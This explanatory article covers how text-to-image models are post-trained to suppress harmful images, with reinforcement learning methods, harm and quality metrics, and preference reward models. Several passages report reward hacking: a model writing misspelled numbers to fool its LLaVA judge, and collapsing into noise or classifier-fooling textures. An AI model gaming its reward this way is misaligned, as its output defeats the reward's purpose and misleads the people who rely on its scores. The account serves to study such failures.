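# Post-training text-to-image models to suppress harmful images

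## How text-to-image models are trained, tuned and tested

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, Flux or Google's Imagen, produces an image from a written prompt. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large collection of captioned images, from which it learns to draw what a caption describes. Many then train it further for goals not stated in the prompt, such as a small file, a pleasing picture or the absence of harmful content. Post-training is any further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It is one of several points at which a developer can act against harmful images (pornography, gore, hate imagery, depictions of self-harm), and it is easy to confuse with the others, especially the filters that many services place around the model.

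### From prompt to picture

When a user types a prompt such as "two brown dogs on a beach", a network called a text encoder first turns the words into numbers that guide the image generation. Developers often use existing encoders. Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), uses existing text models that were frozen, meaning their weights did not change during training. One of these came from CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same space, so that the closeness of an image to a sentence measures how well they match.

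Next the program fills a grid with random numbers. A second network, the denoiser, turns this noise into an image over many small steps, commonly around 50. At each step it estimates the noise from the current grid and the encoded prompt, and the program subtracts a small part of that estimate. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) explains that removing all the noise at once would be too hard. The composition forms early, and the later steps mostly settle detail. The prompt enters through cross-attention, a mechanism that links each word to regions of the grid. In *A-STAR* (2023), the attention maps for "cat" and "bird" highlighted where the two animals were forming.

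A decoder then expands the finished grid into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 3, the grid is eight times smaller than the image in each direction. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) proposed denoising a smaller grid to save computation, since training a powerful denoiser directly on pixels often took hundreds of days of processor time.

Given a prompt for two dogs, a model generates a different pair from each sample of starting noise. The same prompt can therefore yield a harmless image on one attempt and a harmful one on the next, so researchers speak of the rate at which a model produces harmful images.

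### Pretraining and guidance

To train the denoiser, a program mixes random noise ε into an image x with caption c, which gives z = αx + σε, where α and σ set the proportions of image and noise. The denoiser predicts ε from z and c. The program then adjusts the denoiser's weights to reduce the squared error, ‖ε_θ(z, c) − ε‖², where ε_θ is the prediction, and repeats this over the whole collection of images at every level of noise.

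Many newer models use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, usually in the version known as rectified flow. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it using a straight line between an image x₀ and a sample of pure noise x₁: x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, with t running from 0 to 1. The network learns the velocity along that line, v = x₁ − x₀, again by minimizing squared error. To generate an image, the program starts at the noise end and follows the learned velocity back. The method is attractive for its speed, since straighter paths need fewer steps and a perfectly straight one would need only one.

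Esser and colleagues compared 61 training formulas on two datasets. Plain rectified flow had an average rank of 5.67, behind an established diffusion recipe at 2.88. It achieved the best average rank, 1.54, only when they concentrated training on the middle noise levels. Prediction is harder at these levels than at either end of the straight line between image and noise, where the best prediction is little more than an average. For post-training, the two families are similar enough that "denoiser" can refer to the network in both.

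Nearly all of these models also use classifier-free guidance, a dial for how strongly the prompt counts. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed it on models that draw from a class label, such as a breed of dog, and not from a sentence. They dropped the label at random from some training examples, so that one network learned to denoise both with a label and without. Text-to-image models do the same with the caption. During generation the program asks for both estimates and combines them:

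ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(z, c) − w · ε_θ(z)

When w = 0, this is the network's ordinary estimate given the caption. A larger w pushes the image further from what the network would produce without a caption, which improves individual images but reduces variety. The method is called "classifier-free" because an earlier method needed a separate image classifier for this.

### What pretraining leaves undone

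The squared error measures only how well the network fits the training collection, not whether a picture is good, useful or fit to be seen. The collection also has gaps, because people who write captions tend to name the main subject and leave out the background and composition. Esser and colleagues therefore had a vision-language model, which describes images in words, write new captions for half of their training examples. The share of test images with objects in the requested positions rose from 6.5% to 18%, though accuracy on colours fell from 71.5% to 68.1%.

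Better captions cannot teach a model everything. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) points out that hardly anyone captions an image with its file size, so no prompt can reliably produce a small file. Similarly, people recognize beauty when they see it but seldom describe it in a way a model could learn from.

Pretraining teaches a model to reproduce the associations in its data, which can include harmful ones. The first Stable Diffusion models learned from more than 2.32 billion English image-text pairs scraped from the web. The compilers of the parent collection had labelled its inappropriate images but left them in, and the developers of Stable Diffusion kept them. Schramowski and colleagues looked up the 100 training images closest to the phrase "japanese body" and found explicit nudity in 90%. Although the phrase isn't sexual,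 over 75% of the images Stable Diffusion generated from it showed nudity, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries.

Training a text-to-image model can serve three distinct goals. The first is to follow the prompt, for example by showing two brown dogs on a beach when the user asks for them. The second is to meet wishes the user left unstated, such as that the dogs look attractive and have four legs each. Black and colleagues scored prompt-following and beauty separately for training, and an image can do well on one but not the other, since a beautiful picture of one dog is still wrong if the prompt asked for two. The third goal is to withhold harmful content. For the "japanese body" prompt, this agrees with the user's unstated wishes, because someone who did not ask for nudity probably did not want it. But it conflicts directly with following a prompt written to obtain a harmful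 image, and a model that follows prompts better will, other things equal, also serve hostile users better.

### Where post-training sits

Developers can act before pretraining, after it, or outside the model. Before pretraining, they can filter the data. The model card in *Imagen 3* (2024) lists the removal of unsafe, violent and low-quality images and of unsafe captions. For Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues removed sexually explicit images, images with low predicted aesthetic scores, and near-duplicates. Filtering changes what the denoiser learns from, which reduces harmful output but does not eliminate it. It does not change a pretrained text encoder, which keeps what it learned from its own training data.

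Post-training adjusts a pretrained model's weights so that the same prompt and starting noise produce a different image. Some methods treat the denoising steps as a sequence of decisions and reward the outcome. Others learn from preference pairs, which are two images for the same prompt with one marked as better. Esser and colleagues finished their model with a preference-pair method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which raised the largest version's score on a prompt-following test from 0.68 to 0.71 at the same resolution. They used DPO to improve the images and filtered the training data to reduce sexual content. A post-trained model has therefore not necessarily been trained for safety.

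A safety filter is a separate system that blocks prompts or finished images without changing the generator. Stable Diffusion came with a classifier that checks each generated image and withholds it if it looks explicit. Schramowski and colleagues took prompts whose images they knew the classifier would withhold and entered them on lexica.art, a public site running the model. The site produced the images, apparently without restriction. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also leave out the filter. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) conclude in *No Safe Dose* that for such models, changes made during training are more durable than filters.

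*Safe Latent Diffusion* steers the denoiser during generation. It adds to the guidance formula a third estimate, for a list of unwanted concepts such as violence and nudity, and pushes the image away from it. Because this alters the image itself without changing any weights, it is neither a filter nor post-training. A user of a commercial service who receives a harmless picture or a refusal usually cannot tell which of these layers was responsible.

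### Measuring quality

Training a model to suppress harmful images can also make its harmless images worse, so studies tend to report general image quality alongside safety, often with two measures. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) estimates how much the generated images as a group differ from a reference set of real ones. A lower FID is better, and calculating it doesn't involve the prompts. CLIPScore measures how closely each image matches its prompt, using the closeness of the two in CLIP's shared embedding space for images and text.

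FID and CLIPScore are both coarse measures. Under the strongest setting of Schramowski and colleagues' steering method, FID worsened from 14.43 to 18.76, yet about 64% of users judged the steered images as good as the originals or better. CLIPScore rates the whole match between image and prompt with one number, so it is hard to tell what went wrong with a low-scoring image.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced a more exact test of prompt-following. Its 553 prompts follow fixed templates, such as a photo of a given number of some object, and cover single objects, pairs, counts, colours, relative positions, and the pairing of two colours with two objects. An object detector finds and counts the objects in each image, CLIP classifies their colours, and the image passes only if every element is right. The results matched human annotators' judgements 83% of the time, while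 the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. On counting, GenEval's agreement with the annotators was 22 points higher than CLIPScore's.

That agreement has not lasted. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human annotations on the outputs of eight models. The automatic score was within about three points of the human score for the two oldest models, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image it was 75.4%, compared with 93.1% from people. That 17.7-point gap is far larger than the gains of two or three points that papers commonly report as progress on this test. The detector was trained on older photographs, in which dining tables usually have chairs and people around them, and it failed to detect a dining table in a newer model's picture of one. In a similar audit in *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5, used as a second judge, accepted 190 of 227 images that the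 original GenEval evaluator had failed. A harm classifier trained on older pictures could also become less accurate on images from newer models.

### Measuring harm

The main measure in this field is the unsafe-output rate, the share of generated images that a judge marks as harmful on a stated set of prompts. The judge may be a classifier, a general-purpose model or a person. Friedrich and colleagues define the rate as a probability, Pr[G(y) = 1], where the evaluator draws a prompt from a distribution π, the model generates an image y from it, and the judge G returns 1 for "unsafe". Changing π or G can therefore change the rate even when the model's weights stay the same.

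I2P (inappropriate image prompts) is a commonly used set of test prompts that Schramowski and colleagues released with their steering method. They searched lexica.art's gallery of Stable Diffusion images using 26 keywords for seven kinds of content (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity), and collected the prompts for up to 250 images per keyword. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. The search matched keywords to images rather than to the prompts' wording, and a toxicity classifier flagged only 1.5% of the prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produced inappropriate images 39% of the time, with rates ranging from 34% for harassment to 52% for shocking content. I2P prompts therefore fall between plainly benign and plainly hostile ones. Because they were selected using Stable Diffusion's images, they probably test that model's weaknesses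 more closely than those of other models.

The 39% figure came from two classifiers: Q16, which covers inappropriate content broadly, and NudeNet, which here counted only exposed genitalia. An image failed if either one flagged it. Q16 tends to flag harmless images too, and Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the false-positive rate is roughly equal to the 9% of images still flagged overall under their strongest steering. A result of 9% on I2P with these classifiers may therefore mean that hardly any harmful images are left.

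Friedrich and colleagues show how much scores can vary between judges. They removed every image that their classifier, LlavaGuard, labelled unsafe, trained a model on the remaining data, and generated 10,000 images with it. Four judges then scored the same images.

| Judge | Unsafe-output rate |
|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 16.6% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 19.3% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 9.2% |

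The choice of prompts affects the result even more than the choice of judge. Of the 10,000 images, 1,000 came from benign prompts and 9,000 from hostile ones. LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of the first group and 18.3% of the second, so the overall rate of 16.6% mainly reflects the large share of hostile prompts. An even split would have given just under 10%. Depending on which prompts they used, a developer or a critic could truthfully report a rate as low as 1.2% or as high as 18.3% for this model.

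Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates, provided the prompts and judge stay the same. This model had a lower rate under all four judges than the models trained on the same data with the unsafe images left in. Small differences may still be due to chance. When Friedrich and colleagues repeated the training and image generation with different random seeds, the rate measured by LlavaGuard for the same recipe ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%.

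## Reinforcement learning on the denoising steps

A program that scores finished images can be used to train a model as well as to evaluate it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward function can be any program that returns a number, even one that only measures the size of a JPEG file. Black and colleagues developed a way to apply this to image generators, called denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO).

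### Denoising as a series of decisions

To make an image more likely, the training program has to know how its probability depends on the weights. For a whole image, no practical calculation gives this. Number the denoising steps downwards, so that x_T is the starting noise, x₀ the finished image and c the prompt. Countless different sequences of intermediate grids can lead to the same x₀, and its probability is a sum over all of them:

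p_θ(x₀ | c) = ∫ p(x_T) · ∏ p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) dx₁ … dx_T

This integral has no known formula, but each factor inside it is simple. In many samplers the denoiser determines only the average position of the next grid, μ_θ(x_t, c, t), and the program then adds fresh random noise of a fixed strength σ_t. The next grid therefore follows a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve around that average, and its log-probability is exact:

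log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t, c, t)‖² / 2σ_t² + constant

DDPO uses this by treating the generation of one image as a series of T decisions. The state at each step is the prompt, the step number and the current grid, s_t = (c, t, x_t). The action is the next grid, a_t = x_{t−1}. The policy, which assigns probabilities to actions, is the Gaussian above. The reward is zero until the last step, when the program scores the finished image as r(x₀, c).

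The goal is to raise the average reward, J(θ) = E[r(x₀, c)]. Since ∇p = p · ∇log p for any probability p, the gradient of this average equals the average of the reward multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability of the whole sequence. That probability is a product, so its logarithm is a sum over steps. The starting noise does not depend on the weights and drops out, which leaves the policy gradient:

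∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

The program no longer needs the integral, because it averages over sequences it generated itself, in which every grid is known. At each step of generating a sequence, random noise pushed the grid slightly away from the denoiser's average. Training moves that average in the direction of the push if the finished image scored well, and in the opposite direction if it scored badly.

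To judge whether an image did well or badly, Black and colleagues kept a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, then subtracted the mean from the image's reward and divided by the standard deviation. The result is the image's advantage, A, which measures how much better it did than expected. An image therefore doesn't get a higher advantage just because its subject always gives small files.

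Strictly, the formula holds only for images made with the current weights, which would allow a single update per batch. To make several updates, DDPO weights each step by an importance ratio, the step's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones:

ρ_t = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_θ_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

The estimate becomes unreliable when the new weights move far from the old. DDPO therefore borrows a safeguard called clipping from proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and maximizes

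min( ρ_t · A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

This expression stops growing once the ratio rises above 1 + ε for a good image or falls below 1 − ε for a bad one, so moving the ratio further in that direction has no benefit. Black and colleagues needed a very narrow range, with ε = 0.0001. In each round, they generated 256 images and made four updates. They updated only the denoiser, not the text encoder.

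### Weighting whole images instead

Reward-weighted regression is a simpler alternative. The program generates images, gives each a weight that rises with its reward, such as exp(βr) up to a constant, and trains the denoiser on the weighted images with the squared error used in pretraining. A cruder version trains only on the tenth of the images with the highest reward. Both versions treat the finished image as a single decision and ignore the steps that led to it.

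The weakness of reward-weighted regression is its squared error. In theory, the method should weight the log-probability of the whole image, which nobody can calculate, and the squared error relates only to a bound on it. In Black and colleagues' experiments, DDPO reached higher rewards than either version of reward-weighted regression on every task where they compared them. Part of the gap could have come from how often each method generated new images, since reward-weighted regression used 10,000 per round. When they varied that number, more frequent rounds helped up to a point, but reward-weighted regression still did not catch up.

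### Small files, large files and miscounted turtles

Black and colleagues first used file size as the reward, which is easy to measure. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 with prompts drawn from the names of 398 kinds of animal. All images were 512 by 512 pixels, so file size depended only on how well JPEG could compress them. They rewarded one model for smaller files and another for larger ones.

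The model trained for small files learned to draw animals with smooth surfaces and no backgrounds. The one trained for large files filled its pictures with sharp edges and fine, noisy texture, which JPEG compresses poorly. Neither the prompts nor the rewards specified backgrounds or texture. The experiment shows that a reward on finished images can remove a whole kind of content from a model's output without anyone changing the prompts or labeling that content.

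It also shows that a model can lose what the reward leaves out. After further training to produce large files, the model stopped drawing animals and produced only noise. This earned a high reward because random noise is close to the hardest thing to compress, and the reward had no term for showing the animal named in the prompt.

A more elaborate reward did not solve the problem. In a second set of experiments, Black and colleagues had LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe each image, and rewarded similarity between the description and the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the trained model began to write misspelled number words into the picture. One image showed eight turtles under the text "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA tended to treat such writing as evidence of the number, so the image earned a high reward despite the wrong count. This is an example of reward hacking,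 in which a model raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward.

The same reward worked better for prompts that combined one of 45 animals with riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. After training, the images matched the prompts more closely, even for taking an exam, an activity absent from training. The pretrained model had never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would probably have failed, because there would have been no successful images to reward. It improved because the model learned from other animals on bikes. Most of the pictures also turned into cartoons, although the reward was not designed to favor them. Black and colleagues suggest that such scenes are more often cartoons in the pretraining data, or that LLaVA recognizes simple drawings more easily.

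They had no general remedy for reward hacking. For the examples they showed, they looked through saved versions of each model and chose the last one before the images deteriorated. This works when a person can see the damage, but it works less well when the damage is a gradual loss of variety or a rare harmful image.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) developed a similar method at the same time and added a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Ideally it would compare the two models' distributions of finished images, but those are intractable. Fan and colleagues proved that the sum of the divergences at the individual steps is at least as large as the divergence between those distributions, so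 they penalized the sum instead. When two Gaussians have the same spread, their divergence is the squared distance between their averages, divided by 2σ_t².

The experiments trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 with ImageReward, a reward model learned from human ratings. On the prompt "A green colored rabbit", training without the penalty could give garish colours and unnatural shapes, while training with it kept both the reward and the image quality high. For "Four roses", which is also the name of a whiskey, the pretrained model tended to draw whiskey, but after training it drew flowers. The reward had overridden an association from pretraining, although in this test the model trained on that one prompt.

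The penalty is not always necessary. Black and colleagues ran DDPO without it on the four main DPOK prompts and got higher scores with the same number of images. But on "four wolves in the park", a separate measure of beauty began to fall within 25,000 images, a sign that the model had started to overfit its reward.

### Sending the reward back through the network

DDPO uses only the score that the reward function returns. If the reward function is a neural network, a program can also calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score, and pass that information back through the decoder and the denoising steps to adjust the model's weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, raised a learned beauty score more than 200 times faster this way than with DDPO. They trained only a low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a small set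 of weights added to the model.

Passing the signal back through all 50 steps outperformed reinforcement learning, but passing it back through only the last few worked better. One likely reason is that the gradients grew very large over the longer chain. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) reports that full backpropagation made the model collapse, and its method instead stops at a randomly chosen step. Clark and colleagues found that using the last step alone was the most efficient use of computation. The training still affected the whole process, because every step uses the same weights.

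Two of their demonstrations are directly relevant to suppressing content. In one, they used an object detector to penalize people in images for the prompt "a farmer market". Before training, most of the images had people in the background, and afterwards the images contained only vegetables. In the other, they rewarded images of one animal that a classifier labelled as another, such as a mouse labelled as a cat. The model kept the animal's shape and gave it catlike texture. Training with a classifier can therefore make a model leave something out, but it can also lead the model to produce images that the classifier gets wrong.

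Direct backpropagation requires a differentiable reward, one that changes smoothly as the pixels change. Ordinary JPEG software is not differentiable, so Clark and colleagues wrote a version that is and rewarded images that changed little when compressed. A person's yes-or-no verdict is not differentiable either. Reinforcement learning can use any of these scores, but it needs many more images.

### Flow-GRPO

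Models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 use flow matching, and their usual sampler is deterministic. The velocity at each step fixes the next grid, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the whole image. This causes two problems for a method like DDPO. The next grid no longer has the Gaussian spread that DDPO uses to calculate the importance ratio, and the alternatives require a lot of computation. The model also gets less varied samples to learn from, because nothing varies after the starting noise.

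Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved both problems by putting randomness back into the sampler. Their version of a step of length h is

x_{t−h} = x_t − h · [ v + (σ_t² / 2t) · (x_t + (1 − t)v) ] + σ_t · √h · ε

where v is the network's velocity, ε is fresh Gaussian noise and σ_t sets its strength. With σ_t = 0, this is the ordinary deterministic step. The added term looks obscure, but for a point on the straight line between image and noise, x_t + (1 − t)v is equal to x₁, the pure noise. Each step therefore removes some extra old noise to compensate for the new noise it adds. Liu and colleagues proved that, in the limit of small steps, the grids at every noise level keep the same overall distribution as under the original sampler. With 40 steps, images from the two samplers looked equally good.

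With too little randomness, the reward rose slowly, and with far too much, the images became so poor that they earned no reward. Liu and colleagues generated training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times faster but gave the images blurry details and shifted colours. Training still reached the same reward, because the method only needs to determine which images in a set are better than the others.

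That comparison is the "group relative" part of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers first developed for language models. The program generates a group of images from one prompt, 24 in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and calculates the advantage of image i from the rewards of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose a group contains four images with file sizes of 40, 60, 80 and 120 kB, and the reward is the negative of the size. The mean reward is −75 and the standard deviation is about 29.6.

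| File size | Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kB | −40 | +35 | 1.18 |
| 60 kB | −60 | +15 | 0.51 |
| 80 kB | −80 | −5 | −0.17 |
| 120 kB | −120 | −45 | −1.52 |

Training then makes the steps that led to the two smaller files more likely and those that led to the two larger ones less likely. The 120 kB image has the strongest influence because its file size is furthest from the mean. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that all the steps behind an image share its advantage. The steps that produced a good composition therefore receive the same credit as those that produced a badly drawn detail in the same image.

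Dividing by the standard deviation has a less obvious drawback. Files of 40.0, 40.2, 40.4 and 40.8 kB would receive exactly the same four advantages as files whose sizes differed by a hundred times as much. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with CLIPScore, where gaps of 0.001 may be only noise in the reward model. Much of the training can then go into learning meaningless differences.

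Flow-GRPO puts these advantages into the same clipped expression as DDPO and subtracts a KL penalty. Because each step is now Gaussian, the penalty has an exact formula, proportional to the squared difference between the new model's velocity and the original's. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward based on GenEval's object detector. Its GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 both with and without the penalty, but a separate image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. Black and colleagues had cited evidence that a KL penalty might have the same effect as stopping training early, which is another way to protect quality. Liu and colleagues found instead that the penalized model took longer to train but reached the same reward with its quality nearly intact.

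A score of 0.95 from the detector that supplied the reward is weaker evidence than the same score from an independent test. T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relationships, provides some independent support. The score there for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.29 to 0.54, though the score for texture fell slightly.

Clipping may also protect Flow-GRPO less than it appears to. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, derived the logarithm of the importance ratio for a Gaussian step. It contains a random term with mean zero and the term −‖Δμ‖² / 2σ_t²h, where Δμ is the change in the step's mean. The second term is never positive, so the typical ratio lies below 1. Steps from good images therefore seldom reach the upper limit, and clipping does little to restrain the updates that reinforce them. The size of this shift also varies with the noise level,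 so one clipping range cannot suit every step.

### What the training teaches, skill by skill

A rise from 0.63 to 0.95 could mean that the model learned to draw things it could not draw before, or that it now produces on the first attempt what it used to produce on the fifth. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (November 2026) distinguished between these explanations using the public Flow-GRPO model. They generated 32 images with the original model and 32 with the trained one for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, none of which appeared in Flow-GRPO's training data. Both models used the same starting noises. An image passed only if it contained exactly the requested objects, in the right number, colours and positions.

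For each of GenEval's six skills, they estimated how often a single image passes and how often at least one of k images passes (pass@k). They then found the smallest k at which the original model's pass@k matches the trained model's single-image pass rate.

| Skill | One image: original → trained | At least one in 32: original → trained | Original images needed to match one trained image |
|---|---|---|---|
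| Single object | 84% → 98% | 100% → 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% → 95% | 99% → 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% → 94% | 99% → 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% → 89% | 96% → 97% | 5 |
| Two objects, each with its own colour | 37% → 79% | 90% → 98% | 8 |
| Position | 16% → 94% | 69% → 100% | more than 128 |

For single objects, pairs, counting and colours, the original model could already satisfy almost every prompt within 32 attempts. Training made the successful images more common, which Zhang and Liu call sharpening. Across every skill except position, a user could get 90% of the improvement without any training by generating eight images and using the detector to pick the best one.

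The result was different for prompts about position, such as "a cup left of an umbrella". The original model failed all 32 times on 31 of the 100 position prompts, while the trained model passed 93% of the time on those 31. Even 128 images from the original model did not match one from the trained model. Zhang and Liu call this unlocking. The original model could often draw the objects but not arrange them. When both objects appeared in images for these 31 prompts, the original model placed them correctly 5% of the time and the trained model 98%.

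Their explanation starts with the chance that a group of images contains no success. If each image passes with probability p, that chance is (1 − p)^G for a group of G images. At p = 1% and G = 24, 79% of groups contain no example of the correct arrangement to reinforce. Training also cannot make the sampler explore more widely, because the strength of its noise is a fixed setting. But all prompts share one set of weights, so when many prompts fail for the same reason, training on successes from some can fix the others, as with Black and colleagues' dolphin. Zhang and Liu tested this explanation's predictions but did not measure the shared gradients directly.

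The same arithmetic applies to a reward meant to remove harmful images. If 1% of a prompt's images are harmful, 79% of groups of 24 contain none, and those groups give the model no harmful example to learn to avoid. Training on that prompt alone would be slow to eliminate the last rare failures. Progress would depend largely on whether suppression carries over from prompts where harmful images are more common.

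Zhang and Liu also tested whether such learning carries over to new objects. They trained their own version on position prompts that used only 60 of GenEval's 80 kinds of object, then tested it on prompts that the original model had never solved in 32 attempts. After 26,000 training images, hardly any of these prompts had improved. After 78,000, the success rate was 45% when both objects had appeared in training and 14% when neither had. Another 17,000 images improved neither figure. This was a single training run with far less computation than the public model received, so the gap might close with more. Still, the model did not learn "left of" as a general rule that applied at once to every object, and its reward rose early, before it had gained much new ability.

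Both kinds of improvement made the images less varied. The average difference between images for the same prompt fell by about a third, and it fell almost as much when Zhang and Liu compared only correct images. For position prompts, the trained model tended to repeat one layout, with two separate objects on a plain background.

The KL penalty preserved some failures along with the image quality. Given the prompt "a purple bear", the original model drew a purple toy, which the detector classed as a teddy bear and rejected. The model trained with the penalty kept drawing toys and failed all 32 times. The model trained without the penalty drew a purple animal and passed all 32 times. However, nearly everything it drew had the same pale background, and it did worse than the original on ten prompts. For "a white sandwich", the model trained without the penalty passed once in 32 attempts, compared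 with nine times for the original model and 27 for the one trained with the penalty.

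## Rewards for beauty and human preference, and their side effects

File size and object counts are easy to compute, but no formula can measure whether people will like a picture. Researchers therefore collect human ratings and train a reward model to predict them for new images. Black and colleagues used the aesthetic predictor from LAION, the organization that compiled the larger collection from which Stable Diffusion's training data was drawn. Three later reward models are trained to predict how much people will like a picture given its prompt. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited annotators to rank images. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected choices from the users of a web app and trained PickScore on them. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) trained HPSv2 on an even larger set of rankings.

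### Whose ratings, and of what

| Reward model | Raters | What they did | Underlying network | Was harm a criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | Contributors to earlier rating datasets | Gave 176,000 ratings to single images, from 1 to 10 | CLIP | No |
| ImageReward | Trained, paid annotators | Ranked images for the same prompt (136,892 pairs) | BLIP, another image-and-text model | Yes |
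| PickScore | 4,375 web-app users | Chose the better of two images or a tie (583,747 examples) | CLIP | No |
| HPSv2 | 57 contractors, including 7 checkers | Ranked images for the same prompt (798,090 choices) | CLIP | Not among the criteria named |

The LAION predictor applies a linear formula to CLIP's numerical description of an image. It does not use the prompt, so an attractive picture of the wrong subject can still get a high score. Most of the highest-rated images in its training data are artworks.

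The other three compare images made from the same prompt. ImageReward and PickScore turn a pair of scores, s₁ and s₂, into a predicted choice:

P(first image preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the network to make these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

PickScore predicted users' choices with an accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for human experts. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they had to guess what the person who wrote the prompt had in mind. ImageReward scored 61.1% on this test. On Xu and colleagues' own test, which used different rules for ties, ImageReward scored 65.1% and PickScore 62.8%. Each model did better on choices from the kind of rater it was trained on. "Human preference" in this literature therefore means the preference of a particular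 group of people working under particular instructions.

Only ImageReward's instructions are known to have covered harm. Annotators ticked a box if an image contained sexual, violent or defamatory content or caused them discomfort. They were generally told to rank a less toxic image above one that matched the prompt better, but a clearly better match could rank higher if it was only slightly harmful and did not touch on a sensitive area. Nudity was acceptable when the prompt called for art, but not in images of real people. Annotators rated prompt match and visual fidelity on seven-point scales but had no such scale for harm. The reward model learned from the final rankings, so the ticked boxes could affect it only by changing the order of the images.

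Kirstain and colleagues did not ask their users about harm. They blocked prompts containing certain phrases and banned users who generated sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, but acknowledged that some of this material remained in their dataset, Pick-a-Pic. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier audit involving some of the same researchers found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic. They do not say how much it found or in which version of the dataset. Version 1 is still in use. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes training an image generator on it, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses it to predict the choices of individual users.

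Wu and colleagues say that the rankings for HPSv2 were influenced by how well an image matched its prompt and how attractive it looked. Most of their prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion. Many contained stock phrases meant to improve the picture, and 28.5% included "artstation", the name of a site for digital artists. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences, which also sharply reduced the number that a classifier rated as highly unsuitable. HPSv2 therefore had fewer examples from which to learn to score such content either high or low.

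### From photographs to drawings

Black and colleagues used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion v1.4 on the LAION predictor's score, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The original model produced naturalistic pictures, but as the score rose, the animals turned into stylized drawings. For the prompt "wolf", the average score of 50 images rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after the predictor had scored 20,000 images during training. Both averages had a standard error of 0.03, so chance in sampling is unlikely to explain the increase, though the result covers only one prompt.

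The prompts didn't ask for drawings, but the predictor had learned from ratings that favored artworks, and training on its scores made the model produce drawings almost always. It's debatable whether this counts as a failure, because the prompt "wolf" doesn't ask for a photograph either. But the predictor doesn't use the prompt, so a drawing would receive the same score even if the prompt were "a photograph of a wolf".

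The score rose about as much for 38 animals left out of training, and it also rose, though less, for 50 everyday objects such as toasters and coffee cups. This could help or hurt safety, because a reward that discourages nudity, or happens to encourage it, might also affect prompts nobody thought to include.

### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

Preference scores, used in moderation, pick out images that people like. Xu and colleagues generated 64 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and kept the one with the highest score. People preferred the image chosen with ImageReward to the model's ordinary output about 73% of the time, and the image chosen with PickScore about 72% of the time. Training the model on the same scores gave smaller gains, with win rates of about 58% for ImageReward and 57% for PickScore.

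Longer training can produce reward hacking. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of different rewards: HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, a vision-language model that judged whether the image matched the prompt, and HPSv2 combined with the detector. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image from a sequence of visual tokens instead of denoising it, so their results are better evidence about the rewards than about denoising models.

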